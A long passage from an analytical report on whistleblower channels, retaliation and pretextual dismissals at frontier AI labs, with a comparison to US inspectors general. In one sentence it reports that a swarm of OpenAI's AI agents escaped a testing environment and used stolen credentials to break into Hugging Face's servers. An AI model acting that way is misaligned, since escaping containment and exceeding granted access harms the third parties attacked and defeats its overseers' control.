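On the safety track, Compliance can pass the concern to senior leadership, to the Safety Advisory Group (the company's internal safety committee) or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's leadership can override the advisory group, though the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The board committee sits above the executives, but the engineer can't count on reaching it, because Compliance and the experts decide whether to escalate. On both tracks, a response could also come too late. The misconduct track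 allows an update on day 30, more than two weeks after the launch. The safety track has no deadline, although California law separately requires monthly updates for some reports of catastrophic risk.

OpenAI does better on the right to report outside the company. Staff may report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI, which promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. The policy points them to the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues. But the outside authorities it lists are all government bodies, such as regulators, the police or Congress, and don't include outside evaluators. That gap drew attention in October 2026, when three dismissed safety researchers alleged that the company had punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*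 (2026) reported the allegations and OpenAI's denial.

Protection also depends on location. In its EU appendix, OpenAI acknowledges that EU law may protect people who go to the media or civil society groups in limited circumstances, for example after an internal report gets no proper response in time. An engineer in San Francisco can't rely on that appendix.

### Complaints about executives at other labs

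The version of Anthropic's policy that AIWI reviewed in December 2025 has a recusal rule. Reports of breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, go to its Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, it goes to Anthropic's president instead. This is clearer than OpenAI's promise to check for conflicts, because the reporter can see in advance who will get the report. The president is still an executive, though, and may want a launch to go ahead as much as the officer does.

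Anthropic updated the policy in February 2026, adding reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally about a possible breach. A separate, unpublished policy covers violations of law and other company rules.

Meta may be planning a reporting channel without recusal. It told the Future of Life Institute that it is developing a protocol for reports about catastrophic AI risks and breaches of its own safety framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously, but all reports will ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Unless Meta adds an exception, the Chief AI Officer will receive complaints about their own conduct. Meta's general whistleblower policy is available to its staff but not to the public.

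Google DeepMind and xAI still publish no policy. Google's code of conduct describes several ways to raise concerns and prohibits retaliation. The company gave the institute more detail in a survey. xAI says employees can raise "imminent threats to public safety" with government agencies, but that wording might exclude a danger that takes months to appear.

The Future of Life Institute scores these policies on 29 items, each out of 10, and averages the scores across five categories. The table shows the overall scores from its November 2025 and July 2026 assessments, followed by the July scores most relevant to capture.

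| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, November 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Overall, July 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Impartial recipient | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent, expert investigators | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Separate route for complaints about executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel run by an outside company | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
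| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tracking of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tens in the table overstate how much an outside operator protects. A company such as NAVEX can keep a reporter's name from the lab and may hold a record that is harder to lose. But it passes the report back to the lab, whose own staff investigate and decide. At OpenAI, for example, Compliance manages the anonymous line.

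Appeals are almost entirely missing. Judging by the institute's scores, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives the engineer a formal right to an independent review if Compliance says the missing test was a business decision. Google got half marks for appeals, but its scores are based on what it told the institute, and outsiders can't check them against a published policy.

### How far to trust the scores

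The gaps between the top three labs are too small to mean much. In July, the institute gave OpenAI a zero for two-way anonymous reporting, down from a ten in November, although the company's January policy describes that feature. Restoring the ten would raise OpenAI's overall score by 0.25, to about 5.6, level with Google. A zero can also mean that the institute found no information, so Anthropic's zero for complaints about executives doesn't prove that no such route exists.

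OpenAI's score of ten for the same item looks generous. OpenAI told the institute that people making reports can go to a board member or board committee, but its published policy lists neither as a contact. It also got full marks for acknowledging reports within a week and giving feedback within three months, which is misleading for an engineer with a safety concern because those deadlines appear only on the misconduct track.

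On the AI-specific items that describe the missing test, OpenAI's lowest score was two out of ten, for protecting people who report the suppression of safety results or the deception of evaluators, regulators or the public. Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored ten on that item. From the survey's list of concerns that a policy might explicitly cover, OpenAI left out misleading communications to outsiders about AI capabilities.

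Meta's overall score more than doubled between the two editions after the company described its policies in the survey. Some of the new information was about a protocol that Meta was still writing, so the rise may reflect plans more than working protections.

A policy's score cannot show whether a lab follows its rules, so AIWI ranks transparency separately from quality, as its *AI Companies* explains. A company at level 0 discloses that it has a policy, at level 1 it publishes the policy, and at level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation. Of the six labs AIWI tracks, only OpenAI and Anthropic have reached level 1, Anthropic with a partial policy, and none has reached level 2.

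This is an unusually poor record. The institute doesn't score Microsoft, but praises it among other large companies for transparency, including yearly whistleblowing statistics. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic may be closest to publishing such statistics, because it has committed to monitoring and to internal and external reviews of compliance with its policy. It has also informally shared some usage information in a review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

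Publishing numbers would help the public, but employees first need to know how their company's channel works. Many of the current and former lab insiders AIWI interviewed did not know about or understand their company's system. One said it was "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. A former insider said managers automatically found out when someone attended training on how to report. AIWI gives no counts, and people who talk to a whistleblower support group may distrust their employers more than most. Even so, if managers learn who took the training, that can expose employees before they file a report.

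### When the whole leadership wants the launch

Recusal works best when the executive has deceived the rest of the leadership. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research executive would lose 100 if the launch were delayed, 70 from blame for hiding the test and 30 from a fall in the value of company shares. The other leaders didn't know about the test, so each would lose only the 30. They also think launching carries a 20% chance of a scandal in which each of them would lose 200, an expected loss of 40.

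| Who decides | Cost of delaying | Expected cost of launching | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executive | 100 | 40 | Launch |
| Another leader who didn't know | 30 | 40 | Delay |
| Another leader who approved the omission | 100 | 40 | Launch |
| Another leader who didn't know but owns twice the shares | 60 | 40 | Launch |

Replacing the executive with a leader who didn't know about the test changes the decision. If the replacement approved the omission, recusal achieves nothing. The last row is more troubling, because that leader has no wrongdoing to hide. Recusal removes the executive's personal reason for hiding the test, but not the financial interest that the leaders share.

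The leaders also share some reasons not to launch, since a serious attack using the model could ruin the company. Recusal gives a chief executive who didn't know about the test a chance to act before the launch. It is much less useful when the chief executive set the launch date and made clear that nobody should endanger it.

Recusal also has to cover people who depend on the reported party. If the research executive steps aside but still sets the bonuses of the experts who review the test, those experts still have a reason to be lenient. For a report about the chief executive, this rule excludes almost everyone in the company. The board then has to handle the case, with technical advisers whom the chief executive can't dismiss. A lab may struggle to find such advisers on its own staff, since few people understand the test and many of them probably worked on the launch.

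Stepping aside from the investigation isn't enough if the executive can still approve the launch while it continues. But barring the executive from the launch decision over one report would let anyone with a grudge remove an opponent for two weeks. A reasonable compromise is to have someone else approve the launch while an independent reviewer checks the test logs, which might take only a day or two.

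That compromise requires someone who can stop a launch, and the labs' safety frameworks often leave unclear who that is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* examined twelve companies and found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and the highest was Anthropic's 75%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

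A lab can fix some of this itself. It can name a substitute for every recipient, lock the evidence when a report arrives and give its board committee money to hire its own experts. But if the directors also want the launch, the engineer needs a recipient whose job and pay don't depend on the lab.

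## Retaliation and pretext: how reporters are punished

The lab pays both the engineer and the recipient of the report. Retaliation can range from a dull project or a smaller bonus to dismissal, and it is hard to show that the report was the cause. An engineer who loses their job three weeks after reporting the missing test hasn't necessarily suffered retaliation, because people who report problems sometimes break rules or do bad work too.

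A company that wants to punish a reporter will rarely admit it. It will give a pretext, which is a stated reason that hides the real one. A pretext can be factually true. Suppose the engineer wasn't sure how serious the result was and sent two pages of the test log to a friend at an outside evaluator, against company rules. The company finds the email and fires the engineer. The engineer did break the rule, but the firing is still retaliation if the company would only have warned someone who sent the same email and had reported nothing.

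### When the employer writes the rule, finds the breach and sets the penalty

Confidentiality is an unusually good pretext for punishing a reporter at an AI lab. Most of what a safety researcher handles is confidential to some degree, and safety work often involves discussing it with outsiders. A rule broad enough to cover all of this will also prohibit ordinary work, so staff learn from custom what they can share. A company can tolerate a practice for a year and then enforce the same rule against one person.

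The employer also decides whose messages to read. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has 1,000 employees and 60% of them have at some point shared a document more freely than the rules allow. Ordinary checks catch 1% of them. Twenty employees then raise safety concerns, and the company reads all of their messages.

| | Employees | Broke the rule | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
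| Raised a concern | 20 | 12 | 12 | 60% |
| Raised no concern | 980 | 588 | about 6 | 0.6% |

All eighteen people the company caught had broken the rule, so it can defend each dismissal on its own facts. But an employee who had raised a concern was a hundred times as likely to be caught as one who hadn't. Nobody could discover this disparity from a single case, and the fired employee can't see the other cases.

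To prove that the stated reason for the dismissal was a pretext, the engineer would need to know who else broke the rule and what happened to them. The company has those records, and it will probably cut off the engineer's access on the day of the dismissal. Copying the records beforehand would be another breach. The company may also refuse to discuss the details, claiming, sometimes correctly, that they would reveal the information it is trying to protect.

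Labs have good reasons to punish leaks. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI criticised the "Right to Warn" letter because it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary. Achiam thought that disclosing confidential information from a frontier lab could be dangerous even with good intentions, and argued that lab leaders had let employees worry about AI risk in public for years on one condition: "don't break trust!" Protection for reporters can also be too broad. If labs could never fire anyone who had raised a concern, an employee who expected to be fired for good reason could file a report first to prevent it.

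Outsiders usually have to rely on indirect signs of pretext, such as a dismissal soon after a report, a stated reason that keeps changing, or a penalty harsher than others received for similar conduct. Timing is the easiest sign to observe, but it is weak evidence because a genuine leak investigation and an act of revenge could both end in a dismissal within a month of the report.

### How often reporters suffer retaliation

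The best recent figures on individual cases come from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a US group that supports whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, reading published interviews and press reports rather than questioning the whistleblowers themselves, and recorded whether the person had suffered retaliation and in what form.

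| Outcome | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Any retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust termination | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Little or no effect on career | 23–40% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

The ranges reflect gaps in the evidence. Beri and Baker counted every unclear case as a "no" for the lower figure and as a "yes" for the higher one, so between 17 and 20 of the 30 people suffered retaliation. The ranges don't account for sampling error, so even if the 30 were a random sample of everyone who reports wrongdoing, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

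The whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied aren't a random sample. They were listed because they were famous, and punishment makes a whistleblower's story more newsworthy. Suppose only 20% of all reporters suffer retaliation, but those who do are five times as likely to become famous. The lists would then contain 100 punished reporters for every 80 unpunished ones. Retaliation would appear in 56% of cases, almost exactly Beri and Baker's lower figure. The study therefore doesn't show that most reporters are punished.

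Other biases could lower the figure. Beri and Baker included only people whose tips succeeded, which leaves out anyone whose employer removed them before their report had any effect. Press reports are also more likely to mention a firing than a bad performance review. None of the cases is recent enough to involve a frontier AI lab under today's pressures, and 43% took place in government, where employment rules and secrecy laws are different.

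Researchers can avoid relying on famous cases by asking a random sample of employees whether they have reported misconduct and whether they suffered for it. But employees who missed a promotion often don't know why, so some will wrongly blame their report and others will never learn that it was the reason. A survey of current staff also misses everyone the company has already pushed out. And the average rate of retaliation would mostly reflect routine complaints. Personnel matters made up more than half of the hotline reports that Stubben and Welch studied, and someone who reports a rude colleague probably runs less risk than someone who accuses a research executive of hiding a failed test.

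Fear of retaliation can stop people from reporting even if retaliation is rare. Beri and Baker found that this fear had worried at least 43% of their whistleblowers, all of whom reported anyway. At least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 47% felt social pressure. The data doesn't include people who stayed silent, who may well have been more afraid.

### How the content of a report identifies the reporter

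Only four of the 30 whistleblowers are known to have sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Four cases are too few to show how often this happens, but an employer could work out who wrote an anonymous report from its contents, without a name field or any metadata. If only eight people knew that the cyberattack test had produced a workable plan, and the report mentions the plan, an executive guessing at random among them would be right one time in eight.

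The engineer can make guessing harder by leaving out details, at a price. The numbers below are invented.

| What the report mentions | People who know it | Chance that a guess is right | What an investigator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety results go missing from launch reviews | 200 | 0.5% | Check every recent review |
| A cyberattack test is missing from this review | 40 | 2.5% | Compare this review with the test logs |
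| The test produced a workable attack plan | 8 | 12.5% | Find the test and repeat it |
| The executive told the team on Tuesday to leave it out | 4 | 25% | Ask for that day's messages |

The most useful report is also the easiest to trace to the reporter, because it identifies the specific review at issue. Without that detail, an investigator would have to check every recent review, and may not finish in time if launch is two weeks away.

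Other clues quickly raise the probability that a suspect is the reporter. Suppose eight people knew about the plan, and the engineer is the only one who argued with the launch team about it. If reporters are five times as likely as other staff to have argued openly first, the probability that the engineer is the reporter rises from 12.5% to about 42%. The executive then finds that the engineer opened the launch file the day before the report arrived. If a reporter is three times as likely as anyone else to have done that, and opening the file had nothing to do with the argument, the probability rises to about 68%.

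That wouldn't be enough for a fair disciplinary hearing, but it might be enough for an executive choosing whom to leave off the next project. In almost a third of such cases, the executive would punish someone who had reported nothing, so the other seven people who knew about the plan have a reason to hope nobody reports it.

A lab can make reporters harder to identify by letting more people see safety results. If 200 employees routinely received the results of every test, a report that mentioned the attack plan would reveal very little about who wrote it. Sending the results to everyone works better than giving them to people who ask, because requests leave a record of who asked. But wider access also makes leaks more likely, and few labs would want to send 200 people a working plan for a cyberattack. They could tell everyone that the test failed and restrict access to the plan.

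Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. An executive who correctly guesses who made a report can claim not to have known, and the reporter would have to show otherwise. Beri and Baker suggest that some whistleblowers go public partly because a punishment is then easier to recognise as retaliation, and the employer may hesitate to impose it.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the security memo

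In spring 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which cites a story in The Information. Aschenbrenner was on the company's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on safety. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation, but neither it nor The Decoder could find out what the two had allegedly leaked.

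Aschenbrenner gave a much fuller account that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and thezvi, a sympathetic blogger, summarised it. Aschenbrenner had written a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its models and research secrets well enough against spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he gave the memo to the board. Human resources then gave him a formal warning for sharing it and called the concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

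According to this account, OpenAI later went through Aschenbrenner's communications and questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier after removing the confidential parts. When he asked what was confidential about it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) in 2027 or 2028. He said his team's public mission already implied those dates. OpenAI also considered him unforthcoming because he couldn't remember everyone he had sent the document to.

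The most important claim is that when OpenAI fired him, it told him he would have got only a warning if he hadn't written the security memo. If OpenAI said that, it came close to admitting that it would have kept a colleague who had shared the same document but never written to the board.

An employer could still defend the remark on the grounds that companies often punish a second offence more harshly, and Aschenbrenner already had a warning. But that warning was for giving a security concern to the board, whose job includes hearing such concerns. If it was unjustified, treating the document as a second offence continued the retaliation. The same can happen in any disciplinary system that counts earlier warnings regardless of what they were for.

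Aschenbrenner is the only public source for the remark. His account could be called self-interested, since OpenAI fired him shortly before equity worth nearly a million dollars would have vested. He turned down an offer to keep the equity if he signed the exit papers. OpenAI had not replied when thezvi wrote, more than a week after the podcast, but it later told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. The document, the written warning and any notes of the final meeting would do much to settle why he was fired.

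### The safety executive dismissed in January 2026

Much less is public about the next dispute. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI fired a top safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

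She objected before she lost her job, but that doesn't show that she lost it because she objected. Senior safety staff object to launches as part of their work, so almost any dismissal of one will follow an objection.

The stated reason also differs from a leak because it involves another possible victim. If the male colleague complained in good faith, he was a reporter too and deserved the same protection from retaliation. OpenAI would then have a good reason not to publish the evidence, and outsiders who demanded it to defend the executive could expose the colleague. But if the complaint was a pretext, keeping the evidence private would hide that.

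A fair process would have kept everyone with a stake in the erotica launch out of the investigation and the decision to dismiss her. The most useful thing OpenAI could disclose without naming anyone is whether it did this. Confirming that it did would remove the most obvious reason to doubt the finding, though it would not prove the finding correct.

### Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni

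The largest dispute began after a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI revealed the incident in July 2026. It asked METR, an outside organisation, to examine what had happened, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak was METR's technical contact inside OpenAI. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and on preserving people's ability to monitor how AI models reason. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

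News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had fired all three. The company said at the time that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*). A week later, the three responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, and each described on X what the company had told them.

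| | What they say OpenAI told them | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The dismissal was for the way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, and he kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

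According to NPR, Korbak said OpenAI gave the reason for his dismissal only verbally, with no details of what he had said or when. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual" and expected OpenAI never to give the three specific concerns in writing.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, adds details that someone with access could check. Wang's inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She told the executive within minutes and again asked the IT department to remove her access. Balesni had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and understood that they supported it. All three denied being the source of a story in The Information about OpenAI models that are harder to monitor, and said the story had damaged their own work.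 They had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, an allegation OpenAI had never put to them.

OpenAI denied retaliating. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that an unnamed research leader sent staff a memo the day before the letter appeared, praising the three researchers' work and denying that they were fired for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot* (Welborn, 2026) quotes a 9 October post in which the company said it had found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the breaches went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also agreed with the letter's recommendations, including the recommendation to bring outside evaluators into the company.

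OpenAI didn't answer questions about which policies the researchers had broken. Bot Mutiny reported no outside review of either side's account by 11 October.

### Where the two accounts conflict

OpenAI called its policies on sensitive information "clear". Korbak and colleagues wrote that nobody had handled an incident like the Hugging Face one before and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". Both can be true if the company had a clear general rule but no agreed way to apply it to METR. A dated copy of the rules, with any guidance Korbak received about METR, would show whether he could have known he was breaking them.

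The reasons don't match either. Korbak says OpenAI mentioned only METR, while OpenAI told Forlini about a pattern of violations and didn't link the dismissals to METR. Perhaps the company told Korbak only part of its case, or the case grew after he left. A written notice giving the reasons on the day of the dismissal would have ruled out one of these explanations and taken OpenAI little effort. The reasons companies have for not discussing former staff in public don't explain why an employer would withhold the details from the employees themselves.

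It is also unclear whether the three were reporters. None of them has described being punished by OpenAI for filing a formal report. Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three had posted on X in September, either calling for AI labs to slow down or raising safety concerns. But 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition to pace AI development, so support for that cause alone is unlikely to have got anyone fired. Korbak has a more specific case. He says he lost his job over contact with the organisation that was investigating OpenAI, and helping an investigator can also be a form of reporting.

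A third possibility fits much of what both sides have said. After The Information published its story on 1 September, OpenAI may have searched for the leaker, failed to connect the three to the story and found other breaches while searching. Nobody has reported that this happened. If it did, whether the dismissals were retaliation would depend on whose messages the company searched. Searching the messages of everyone with access to the leaked material would be ordinary security work, but searching only those of outspoken safety staff would resemble the invented case of the twenty employees.

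The law may not protect the three people OpenAI dismissed, whichever account is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who said existing law doesn't protect Californian whistleblowers who disclose information to private groups or the press. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one, but he withheld judgment on whether the dismissals were right. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, was less cautious and said the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Neither could know at that point what the three had shared.

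### What OpenAI controlled in either case

The public record shows that OpenAI dismissed these people, that all of them did safety work and that they dispute the reasons. It isn't enough to determine whether any of the dismissals was a pretext or was justified. The three disputes also don't prove a pattern, because journalists pay more attention when a lab fires safety staff than when it fires anyone else. To judge whether there is a pattern, one would need to know how many people OpenAI dismisses for mishandling information and how many of them had raised a concern.

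The record shows who held most of the control points. The table leaves out the safety executive because too little about that case is public.

| Control point | Aschenbrenner | Korbak, Wang and Balesni |
|---|---|---|
| Job and budget | OpenAI employed him and ran the investigation | OpenAI employed them and ran the investigation |
| Scope | OpenAI decided that the planning document was a leak | OpenAI decided which conduct broke its policies |
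| Identity | He gave the memo to the board under his own name | They worked with outsiders openly |
| Evidence | OpenAI held his messages and the written warning | OpenAI held their messages, the email records and the policies |
| Outcome | OpenAI chose dismissal over a warning | OpenAI chose dismissal and hasn't published its findings |
| Right to go elsewhere | He says he got a warning for going to the board | Korbak says he lost his job over contact with METR |

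OpenAI held these powers even if it was right about all four people, and an employee deciding whether to speak up can't tell from outside how it used them. A justified dismissal can therefore silence people as effectively as an unjust one. In the earlier example with three independent recipients, the engineer stopped reporting once the risk of exposure and punishment passed about 39%. Someone who put that risk at 30% in September could put it above 39% in October without believing everything in the letter.

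A lab could lower that estimate without giving up its right to fire people who leak. Before dismissing employees, it could tell them in writing which rule they broke and how. It could set out what staff may discuss with outside evaluators, as Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to do. And before searching a reporter's messages, it could require approval from someone the report doesn't concern.

None of this would let the public check a dismissal that has already happened. To check it, someone would have to examine the investigation file, the rules in force at the time, and the penalties other employees received for similar breaches. An independent reviewer could do this without publishing any of it, as long as the lab couldn't dismiss the reviewer.

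## Independence: what inspectors general show about protecting the recipient

The United States has spent nearly fifty years trying to create a reviewer of this kind inside its government. An inspector general works in a federal agency, audits its programmes and investigates misconduct there. Employees can bring complaints to the inspector's office, which has a legal duty to protect their identities. Like a lab's compliance team, the office is close enough to the work to understand it, but it also reports to Congress, which the head of the agency doesn't control.

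Federal law provided for 70 inspectors general in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). Congress created one for the federal health and education department in 1976, after finding weaknesses in the department's audit units, and extended the model to twelve agencies in the Inspector General Act of 1978. A Senate committee saw an "inherent conflict of interest" in having auditors work for the person whose programmes they audit.

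### How the law protects an inspector general

| Control point | Protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Job and budget | The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before a removal, and the larger offices have their own budget accounts | The president doesn't need a good reason |
| Scope | The inspector decides what to investigate | Some agency heads can stop an investigation on national security grounds |
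| Identity | The office must protect the names of employees who complain | The content of a complaint can still identify its author |
| Evidence | The inspector has direct access to agency records and can issue subpoenas | The agency still holds the records |
| Outcome | The inspector writes the findings and normally publishes audits within three days | The inspector can recommend changes but can't order them |
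| Right to go elsewhere | The inspector reports to both the agency head and Congress | The main reports go through the agency head |

The 1978 Act contained only some of these protections. It required the president to give Congress the reasons for removing an inspector general, but not in advance (Congressional Research Service, 2020). In 2008 Congress added the 30 days' notice and gave inspectors general access to independent lawyers, so they wouldn't have to rely on lawyers from the agency they were investigating. It strengthened their access to records in 2016. Amendments in 2022 required a "substantive rationale" for each removal, limited the president's power to put an inspector general on leave, and restricted who could fill a vacancy temporarily.

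Inspectors general must keep both the agency head and Congress informed, a duty called dual reporting. Twice a year, the inspector gives the agency head a report, which the head must send to Congress within 30 days. The head may add comments but can't change the text. The deadline is seven days for reports of "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. Both kinds of report reach Congress through the agency head, whom they may criticise.

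The president appoints half of the inspectors general, with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the rest. Gary Kepplinger, then general counsel of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, argued in 2009 that an inspector is more independent the further the appointer is from the agency. By that standard, the president is a better appointer than the agency head, except when a complaint is about the president.

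### The 2019 complaint

The intelligence agencies share an inspector general, who works under a separate statute with similar rules. On 12 August 2019, an intelligence officer sent the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, a complaint that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely election opponent. Atkinson had 14 days to assess it. He found it credible and urgent, and on 26 August he passed it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence. Maguire then had seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress.

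Maguire held the complaint back after consulting the White House and the Justice Department, both of which answered to the president, the reported party. The department's lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an "urgent concern" under the statute, because it was about the president's conduct and not an intelligence activity that Maguire oversaw. Their reading was arguable, although dozens of inspectors general later signed a letter disputing it. But the lawyers who decided that the complaint was out of scope worked for the reported party, and Maguire withheld it because of their decision.

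Atkinson couldn't overrule Maguire, but he could write to the committees, and on 9 September he told them that there was an urgent complaint he wasn't able to show them. The committees demanded it, the press picked up the story, and the complaint reached Congress on 25 September, 44 days after the officer filed it and 23 days after the deadline. If Atkinson had reported only to Maguire, Congress might never have known to ask for the complaint.

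In April 2020 Trump said he had lost confidence in Atkinson and gave notice that he would remove him in 30 days, but put him on leave immediately. The Washington Times (2025) describes the 2022 amendments as a response to Trump's removal of two inspectors general in 2020.

### The removals of January 2025

President Biden followed the new rules when he removed the Railroad Retirement Board's inspector general in 2024. President Trump ignored them on 24 January 2025. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that 17 inspectors received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities", while the Congressional Research Service counts 18 removals. Among Cabinet-level agencies, only the inspectors at Justice and Homeland Security kept their jobs (Cornett, 2025, *Report Outlines Contributions of Inspectors General Fired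 by Trump*). The dismissed inspectors' agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

Eight of the inspectors sued, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* follows the lawsuit through July 2026. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost certainly violated the Act because Congress had received neither the notice nor the reasons. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors, holding that losing 30 days in office was not irreparable harm and that the president could give proper notice and remove them again a month later. She put the remaining claims on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a related case, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for the next round of motions. By then, eighteen months after the emails, the inspectors had won neither reinstatement nor back pay.

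The ruling effectively treated the notice rule as worth one month in office. A president who breaks it may eventually owe some back pay, but in the meantime the inspector general is gone and someone else takes over the investigations.

In the related case, Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 that Congress can't stop the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Inspectors general never had protection against removal without cause, but the decision makes it doubtful that Congress could give it to the ones the president appoints. The Court left some questions open, including the status of lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

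A second decision that day may help the dismissed inspectors. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the Court refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, because she had not received the process required by statute. The inspectors also argue that required steps were skipped. Their case is weaker, though, because the president can remove a governor only for cause but can remove an inspector for almost any reason given in writing.

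### Money, vacancies and output

Inspectors general share a council that trains their staff, investigates complaints against them and runs a website for their reports. Their offices mostly fund it from their own appropriations. In September 2025 the White House budget office declined to release the council's money, which shut it down for more than a month. The website went offline, along with several inspectors' own sites and some of the forms for reporting fraud and abuse. The administration released funds in November. The council had a separate budget account, but the executive still controlled when the money became available. Because the offices had put their complaint forms on a shared system, one funding decision closed several reporting channels at once.

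Inspector general offices have shrunk. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that Cabinet departments' inspectors general issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports from October 2025 to March 2026 than the 2020–2024 average. The Partnership is a non-profit that has criticised the administration's staff cuts. The last column below is a rough calculation from its figures.

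| Inspector general's office | Staff since December 2024 | Investigative reports | Reports per member of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% | −35% |
| Education | −28% | −54% | −36% |
| Housing | −25% | −59% | −45% |
| Average Cabinet department | −19% | −25% | −7% |

In the three offices with the deepest staff cuts, investigative reports fell much faster than staff numbers. The Partnership attributes this to most investigations being optional, so a short-staffed office drops them first. An inspector who was reluctant to embarrass the administration would produce the same pattern. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a left-leaning think tank, noted that few inspectors general had published investigations of alleged misconduct by the administration in its first nine months. It thought fear of retribution might be part of the reason, and also blamed inaction by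 Congress.

Separating these explanations would require comparing offices that lost their inspector with offices that didn't, after allowing for staff cuts. Only two Cabinet-level inspectors kept their posts after the January removals, too few for a useful comparison, and long government shutdowns disrupted work in the same period. A report on one clinic also counts the same as a report on a whole department. The counts show that oversight shrank, but not how much of the decline came from lost independence.

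For *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*, NOTUS spoke to 11 current and former staff who said that new inspectors general had promoted the president and his appointees in ways that broke with their offices' legal independence. By June 2026, political appointees had also taken management jobs in some of the offices, a clear departure from past practice. People who talk to reporters about a new boss are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy, so 11 accounts can't establish how common such conduct is among inspectors general.

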